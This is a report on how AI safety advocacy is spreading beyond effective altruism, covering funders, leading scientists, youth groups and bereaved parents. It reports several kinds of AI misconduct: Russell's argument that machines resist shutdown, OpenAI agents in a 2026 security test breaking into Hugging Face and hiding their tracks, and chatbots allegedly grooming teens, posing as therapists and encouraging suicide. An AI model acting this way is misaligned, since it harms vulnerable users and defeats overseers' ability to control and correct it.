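# AI safety's new messengers: advocates and coalitions outside effective altruism

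## What links AI safety to effective altruism, and why do some advocates want to loosen the link?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and time. AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing mass harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it. People in the field call this danger catastrophic risk, and use existential risk only for the part that threatens human extinction or permanent disempowerment. EA supplied much of the field's early money, staff and arguments. Since 2023, people outside EA have also begun to demand limits on AI in public. Most are in the United States, and they include scientists, students, bereaved parents, state officials, national-security figures and populist conservatives. Some AI safety advocates welcome them partly because they are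 not effective altruists.

### How a charity movement came to fund AI safety

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save strangers abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. Wealthy donors later took up the idea and wanted their money to do as much good as possible. According to *Effective Altruism*, an AFP report in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to found GiveWell, which compares charities by results, and two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income.

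Effective altruism's concern with AI grew from an extension of the same reasoning. Some effective altruists argued that if distance in space does not reduce the value of a life, neither does distance in time. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer summarises their conclusion that losing all future generations would be a catastrophe far larger than any short-term concern, so preventing it should come first. This position, called longtermism, implies that a small cut in the probability of extinction can outweigh a large and certain benefit to people alive now. The focus on AI as a cause of extinction came largely from the rationalists, a neighbouring online community whose central writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

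Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did more than any other funder to turn that conviction into institutions. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed over $4 billion in grants since 2014, including over $1 billion in 2025, according to a copy of its home page at Longterm Wiki. Those totals cover every cause it supports, including air quality and housing, so they are a poor measure of its AI funding. The individual grants below are more informative. Their amounts come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), except the last two, which come from the grant records in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* and *FAR.AI*.

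| Recipient | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer of ChatGPT | 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Founding grant |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | First group of policy fellows |
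| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Grant to the group behind the 2023 extinction statement |
| RAND Corporation | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND Corporation | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1.87 million | "Exit grant", about a year of running costs |
| FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | September 2025 | $28.7 million over three years | Technical research, fellowships, governance |

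The movement and the field also share people. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, then ran technology and national-security policy in the Biden White House, then became head of RAND. Karnofsky went from GiveWell to lead Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, he married. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on its board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, now distances himself from EA. The movement and the field are therefore linked through funding, staff, founding organisations and personal allegiance, and a person can have any one of these ties to EA without the others.

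### Two blows to the movement's name

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's most famous donor and an early investor in Anthropic. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article in Khaleej Times, reports that EA grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years.

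A year later OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had EA ties: Helen Toner worked at CSET, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of an EA charity. Fraud had already ruined the movement's reputation for honesty. After the boardroom episode, many people in Silicon Valley also concluded that effective altruists in positions of trust might wreck a company for the sake of a theory.

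### How the label became a weapon in Washington

A third public embarrassment, less noticed outside Washington, came in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story in Fortune, described an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

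Most of the critics in that story wanted more regulation of AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would crowd out concerns about bias, misinformation and privacy, and that a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, an Open Philanthropy document from 2022 had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks.

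By 2025 the accusation was coming from the opposite side of the debate. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wanted as little regulation as possible and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced Sacks's figures to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin have together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. The money is real, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, gave Roytburg a good reason to doubt that it shaped public opinion: most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the donors paid to spread.

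Officials then took up the term. On 27 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The company had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. An EA Forum member reproduced Hegseth's post in *Department of War*. The same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), he said he was directing his department to designate the firm a supply chain risk.

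Attacks on effective altruism (EA) multiplied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Dario Amodei called for slower development. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican, an opponent of EA, describes right-wing commentators tracing the funding behind the calls for a slowdown and repeatedly finding the EA label. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". A White House memo called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), which cites Axios. Critics on the left object for a different reason. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* treats EA as a moral licence for the very rich.

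All this establishes that an EA stigma exists, meaning that audiences trust a person or proposal less because they link it to EA. Its effect on policy is far less clear. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, testified to senators about existential risk, and the Republican Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Two years later, Horizon's tie to EA was public, yet the group had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

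### Who has heard of effective altruism?

Very few US adults have heard of effective altruism (EA). Rethink Priorities, a research group within the EA community, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Some 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a made-up term. When respondents had to explain effective altruism in their own words, 1–2% passed a lenient check and under 1% passed a strict one. The group's previous wave, *Pulse 2024*, gave nearly the same result. The FTX scandal did not make EA widely known. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, the group's first general survey, put awareness at 2.6% under its strictest check in April 2022, before FTX failed.

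Among the few who knew the movement, 65–70% felt positive in 2025 and 20–28% negative. One per cent of 5,600 is 56 people, so these shares have wide margins of error. People who had also heard of FTX rated EA lower than those who had not, at 4.4 against 5.6 under the strict check. This fits the idea that the scandal hurt EA's reputation but does not prove it, because people who follow financial news may differ in other ways. Rethink Priorities reported no such comparison for the OpenAI board crisis.

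The researchers also read a short description of EA to people who did not know it. Their responses were 57% positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative. Republicans were less positive than Democrats (50% against 67%), and their opinion had fallen since 2024. The description put cost-effective charity first and AI last, which is more flattering than anything a voter would have seen in the autumn of 2026. The survey also predates that year's attacks.

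As of spring 2025, then, the stigma around EA was found among officials, staffers, journalists, investors and activists. Voters who have never heard of EA need a spokesperson they find relevant, whether or not that person has ties to it. A congressional aide who knows the label well can look up who pays a spokesperson, so choosing a new one changes little for that aide unless the funding and staff have changed too. Voters could come to share the stigma if party leaders repeat the term until they learn it.

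### Four things that "diversifying" can mean

Advocates who want AI safety to reach beyond EA use one word for several different changes.

New messengers are different people delivering the claim, which may itself stay the same. For example, the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme co-founded by Akshyae Singh, trains video creators to explain AI risk on YouTube and TikTok.

A new frame puts a concern such as children, jobs or national security ahead of extinction. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that existential risk remains his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Long-standing effective altruists and outsiders can both choose whether to use such a frame.

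New coalition partners are organisations with their own members and aims. They work with AI safety groups on a policy but don't share all of those groups' reasons for it. Unlike a hired spokesperson, a partner can refuse or bargain.

Opponents of AI safety advocacy object most to who funds it. Advocates can find new funders, but the public may never notice the change. A group that changes its messengers can still face questions about its origins, as in the dispute over Humans First, a conservative campaign that grew out of a Center for AI Safety project.

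### The argument for diversifying

Its supporters rarely set the case out in full. It needs at least five premises.

1. People who decide on AI policy trust a proposal less when they link it to EA. For the Trump administration in 2026 this is plainly true. For Congress the evidence is mixed, as Romney's reaction and Horizon's Republican placements suggest.

2. The distrust stays with the speaker or funder and does not follow the proposal to its next advocate. This is doubtful. The Economist, in a leader reprinted as the Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, remarks that critics of AI doomerism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". If their real objection is to slowing AI down, they will find something wrong with the next messenger as well. They may not even need a new insult: The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown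 Narrative* applies the EA label to an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees, on the ground that two nonprofits which helped organise it have EA donors or staff.

3. Enough people outside EA care about AI to campaign on it. Here the evidence is strong. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

4. What those people demand comes close enough to what AI safety advocates want. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks it will not: a movement that takes on everybody's grievances will drop existential risk, and the demands that rally a crowd, such as halting data centres, may make poor policy. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that the constituencies which turn up will shape the law. Both can be right. A poll by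 the research group Seismic put existential risk last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group, which is a reason to need allies and also a reason to expect them to want other things.

5. The gains exceed the costs. Leicht counts expert credibility among the field's best assets and fears that a clumsy popular campaign would squander it. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

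Another argument for loosening the link, separate from stigma, is that the field is insular. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about two years before Transformer's article, the main complaints about the field were insularity and overly theoretical argument. The researcher Richard Ngo said outsiders could hardly tell the field's stated motives from a deliberate pursuit of power. Advocates who hold this view think a small group with shared donors and assumptions makes mistakes it cannot see, so they would want people from outside EA involved even if nobody in Washington had heard of the movement.

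### Three tests for the new advocates

Whether a messenger is independent of EA depends on the kind of tie. A scientist may agree with EA's conclusions without taking EA money, and a parents' group may accept a grant while rejecting the philosophy. Agreement alone does not count as a tie, since otherwise nobody who feared AI could be considered independent.

One test is whether the messenger reached an audience that EA-linked advocates could not. "Republicans" is too broad an answer, given where Horizon's fellows worked. A church congregation or the readers of a populist broadcaster's website would be better candidates, but showing that the messenger reached them requires some sign that they listened, not just that someone addressed them.

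The laws and decisions that AI safety advocates demand mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Advocates want testing before release, reporting of dangerous incidents, and the power to halt development. A law on chatbots for children may be a good law and still do nothing about catastrophic risk. It is harder to judge how far a defensive victory advances these demands. In 2025, the Senate voted to strip out a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. The vote preserved the states' power to act on catastrophic risk but did not require any of them to use it.

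## Which scientists warn of catastrophe without coming from effective altruism?

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are the best-known people outside effective altruism (EA) who warn that AI could end in catastrophe. All three had made their names in research long before EA donors took an interest in AI. There is no public record of an EA grant to Hinton, but Bengio's research nonprofit has EA donors, and EA's largest funder helped launch Russell's centre at Berkeley.

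### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, while much of the field thought them a dead end. He helped to popularise backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each connection contributed to an error, which developers still use to train AI models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Google bought his start-up in 2013 and made him a senior researcher. He resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

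Hinton changed his mind because of how digital models can share knowledge. Identical copies of a model can learn from different data on thousands of machines, then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people can only pass on knowledge slowly, through language. He had assumed that machines would need 30 to 50 years to overtake human intelligence, but came to think it might happen much sooner. His personal judgement is now that there is a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within a few decades. He wants governments to slow development down, and has suggested that AI companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety.

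### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In March 2023 Bengio, but not Hinton, signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory. LawZero (2025) called him the most-cited AI researcher in the world and said the project grew out of a change of direction he made in 2023, when he saw how fast private companies were advancing. AI companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without having goals of its own. It could check an agent's proposed actions and block those too likely to cause harm. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research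 pointed to a technical solution.

LawZero started with about $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The donors included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, but also Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Gates Foundation joined later. LawZero's announcement named its first donors but not how much each gave, so it does not show how much LawZero depends on EA money.

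Bengio's first EA grant came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to researchers in Montreal, including him, for work on risks from advanced AI. He began warning the public six years later, after ChatGPT's release. That gap makes it less likely that the grant prompted his warnings.

### Stuart Russell

Russell's standing comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, from which a large share of the field's researchers learned the subject. He did not invent the methods behind current AI, but he was the first of the three to warn of catastrophe, in 2014, when few of his colleagues took the matter seriously.

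Engineers normally build AI by giving a machine an objective to pursue. Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice anything people care about that the objective leaves out, and will resist being switched off because it can't achieve the objective when it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to accept being switched off, since a sensible person will do so only when it is about to do something harmful.

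In July 2023, Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei. He asked lawmakers to require that any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers be shut down, and that systems that break the rules be taken off the market.

Of the three, Russell has the largest known funding tie to EA. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI and another $11.4 million in 2021. His warnings came before both grants, so the money can't be why he holds his views, but it did help give him a centre from which to promote them.

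### Why the builder may be believed, and why not

A philanthropist who funds warnings about AI has to persuade listeners that he understands the technology and has no hidden motive. Hinton can do both more easily, because he helped invent the methods and left a senior job to criticise the result of his life's work. The argument about motive is weaker for Bengio and Russell, who now raise money for research on the danger they describe.

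Politicians use the scientists' standing to support their own proposals. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, asked the Senate to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He quoted Hinton and Bengio and said, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He had some reason to expect an appeal to experts to work, since most Americans tell pollsters that they trust scientists.

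But people who can build a technology may still be bad at forecasting its effects. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet hospitals still need radiologists.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, thinks the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*), so deferring to prizewinners doesn't settle the question. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that engineers will design the goals and limits of future systems, and that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, so anyone who questions Bengio's funders can question LeCun's former employer too.

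Field also surveyed AI researchers and engineers. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Of those, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. So at least a fifth held both views, which fits neither side's account of what experts think. The sample probably overrepresents people who are concerned, because Field recruited some participants through an AI safety fellowship. He also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. But his test included terms such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", so it partly measured contact with the rationalist community.

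Another objection is that scientists who sign a statement from an EA-linked group may be stigmatized by association. The Stanford Review applied the EA label to the 1,300 AI company employees on such grounds, and an opponent could do the same to Hinton. News coverage shows little sign of this so far. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that the international press now regularly introduces him by his Nobel Prize and his nickname, the "Godfather of AI". That is evidence only about journalists, and officials who use EA as an insult may give his credentials less weight.

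### Two statements and a report

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, by then an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as it treats nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was easy to sign because it didn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

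Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address in September 2023. It is less clear how much the statement contributed to the first global AI safety summit, which Britain announced in June 2023, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already met the heads of the main AI companies to discuss safety a week before the statement came out.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The three scientists signed again. The heads of the leading AI companies did not, but the populist broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck did, along with Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually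 added their names. The signatories were a far wider range of people than those of the first statement, but the only documented results are signatures and press coverage, and no law followed from it.

Bengio has had the clearest effect on policy, through less famous documents. After the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments asked him to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and the risks it brings. The 2026 edition's many contributors include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics of predictions that AI will soon transform the world. This range of views makes it difficult to dismiss the report as an EA product. The report makes no policy recommendations, so its influence on any particular law is hard to trace.

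His work for the European Union is easier to trace. He chaired the group that drafted the technical risk-mitigation part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The three have had less success in the United States. In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

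### The September 2026 briefing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. Sanders then invited members of Congress from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. Cotra had spent years at Open Philanthropy, so even Hinton, the most independent of the three scientists, was listed alongside someone who had worked in EA.

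Because this was a briefing, not a hearing, nobody testified under oath and there is no official record, HuffPost Greece notes. Hinton repeated his message to reporters afterwards. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

Almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, who said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. The turnout may have had more to do with Sanders hosting than with Hinton speaking, but the briefing did not bring Hinton a large new audience on the right. Kennedy also tried to get the Senate to fast-track a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control,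 but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the attempt, SBS reports.

Two other bills were already in progress before the briefing, so it didn't prompt either of them. Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on legislation about catastrophic risks. Semafor reported the week before the briefing that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft. SBS attributes the revived talks between the parties to the Hugging Face break-in. Sanders had already planned his own bill, which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September.

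The Sanders–Casar bill is stricter than the 2025 statement. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the statement would allow development to resume under certain conditions. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that it was still in committee in November.

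### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio also joined 20 other authors in warning about AI that improves itself. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. This could cause an "intelligence explosion" that compresses years of progress into months or less.

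Whether the loop speeds up depends on a quantity the authors call *r*, the returns to research effort. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, while better AI adds research labour. After full automation, there are three possibilities:

- If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate.
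- If *r* is above 1, the added labour wins and progress accelerates.

Estimates from past AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months. Those are big assumptions, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited. If experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, the available evidence suggests that better software alone could not set off an explosion.

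They want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI is doing, placing independent auditors inside some companies, and limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow down every company except one it favours.

The list of authors shows how hard it has become to separate independent scientists from EA-linked ones. Hinton and Bengio's co-authors include Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who helped develop the case for longtermism, and Tom Davidson, who used to work at Open Philanthropy and is now at Forethought, a research group that also employs William MacAskill. But they also include Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and senior scientists from OpenAI and Microsoft. The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's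 *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

The paper's documented effect is press coverage. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, covered it on 28 September. By then the Senate talks were under way and Sanders had introduced his bill.

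## How did young people and bereaved parents become advocates on AI?

Young campaigners and bereaved parents took up AI because of existing harms, whereas the scientists mostly warn of future ones. Encode, the best-known youth group, began with racial bias in the courts and later took up frontier AI. The parents became advocates after the deaths of their children, which they blame on social media or chatbots, and most have worked only on child safety.

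### Encode: from bail to frontier AI

In 2020 Sneha Revanur, a high-school student in San Jose, learned that California was about to vote on a bail law, SB 10. It would have abolished cash bail, under which defendants pay to stay out of jail until trial, and courts would have used risk-assessment algorithms to help decide whom to release. Supporters hoped the algorithms would reduce racial bias, according to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*, but Revanur feared they would increase it. She launched Encode Justice that July and joined the campaign against the law, which voters rejected in November. By the time The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021) profiled her at 16, the group was turning to software that monitors students during exams and systems that try to identify potentially violent pupils.

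Encode's first money came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile hostile to the group. Neither that funder nor Encode's first cause came from EA. If anything, Encode started out closer to EA's critics, such as Deborah Raji.

After ChatGPT's release, Encode added catastrophic risk to its older concerns, and it later dropped "Justice" from its name. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means it helped shape the bill and campaigned for it. Encode had been founded independently of EA, but it was now working alongside the political arm of the EA-funded Center for AI Safety.

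After Newsom's veto, Encode worked on a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. The law is Encode's most important success, though it is hard to say how much credit Encode deserves. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and an expert report that Newsom had commissioned improved the second bill's chances.

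Revanur's age attracted attention that a think tank would not have received. She was the youngest participant at Davos in 2024, according to Encode's *Sneha Revanur*, and journalists called her the Greta Thunberg of AI. But the work on SB 53 was ordinary lobbying by a policy staff of three, including a Stanford-trained lawyer.

### The subpoenas

That lawyer, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidation in October 2025. OpenAI had served subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents, on him and Encode as part of its defence against Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing to stop the company from moving away from its nonprofit origins. Encode had supported Musk's side in court. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that this support and Encode's failure to disclose its funding fully raised fair questions (Fortune, 2025). He also said that having a sheriff deliver subpoenas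 was standard procedure and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 (The Decoder).

OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was paying a group that had taken his side, but it is less clear why it needed everything else it requested. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. But the company wanted his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, partner organisations and former OpenAI employees.

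In August 2025, the court that had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston avoided handing over everything for the time being. But every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute.

OpenAI was trying to find out whether Musk, rather than EA donors, was behind its critics. Advocates who drop the EA label can therefore still expect questions about money. Encode would be in a stronger position if it published a full list of its funders.

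### Parents who were already organised

Bereaved parents were lobbying Congress about social media well before chatbots became popular. Tammy Rodriguez of Windsor, Connecticut, lost her 11-year-old daughter, Selena, in 2021. "Before, I was quiet. I was in the background," she said in Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026). By 2024 she was telling Selena's story through a microphone in the Apple store at Grand Central Station.

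Rodriguez and the advocacy groups ParentsSOS and ParentsTogether want Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate's version would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harms such as sexual exploitation and suicidal behaviour. The parents in this coalition come from across the political spectrum, and many had no political experience. The bill passed the Senate overwhelmingly in 2024 but then stalled. On 30 September 2026 Rand Paul, who also blocked John Kennedy's bill on AI agents, stopped the Senate from passing KOSA by unanimous consent.

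These groups gave families harmed by chatbots a campaign to join. ParentsTogether also investigated the products, and in September 2025 it published the results of a test it ran with the Heat Initiative, another child-safety group. Adults using children's accounts spent 50 hours on Character.AI and logged 669 interactions that they considered harmful, about one every five minutes. Because the testers were trying to find harmful responses, the figure is weak evidence of what an average child sees, but it does show how easily the app's safeguards failed.

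Common Sense Media, by contrast, is a large nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents and teachers. Its professional lobbyists draft bills and negotiate with companies.

### Garcia v. Character.AI

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024. That October Garcia, who lives in Orlando, Florida, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Character.AI's app lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that chatbots had sexually groomed Sewell, that one had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, a bot encouraged him to "come home" to it.

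Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that Conway dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. That period ended in April. The parties did not announce the terms, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

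### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. According to their complaint, which Eliza Orlins summarises in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the chatbot mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not stop the conversations.

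OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, according to the company, Adam misused the product and broke its terms of service, he had suicidal thoughts from age 11, and the complaint quotes his chats selectively. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

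The case is still open. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others that make similar claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December, the group had grown to 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), and eight state attorneys general had brought their own suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

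A central question in the 33 cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while the provider of a service is usually liable only if it was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT, and that these design choices are product defects.

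### The hearing, and what the companies changed

Garcia, Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Raine said ChatGPT had turned from a homework helper into a confidant and then "a suicide coach". The anonymous mother said chatbots had turned her son against the family's church by persuading him that Christians were sexist and hypocritical, a complaint likely to matter to religious conservatives. The Christian broadcaster CBN News reported all three accounts to that audience in *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*.

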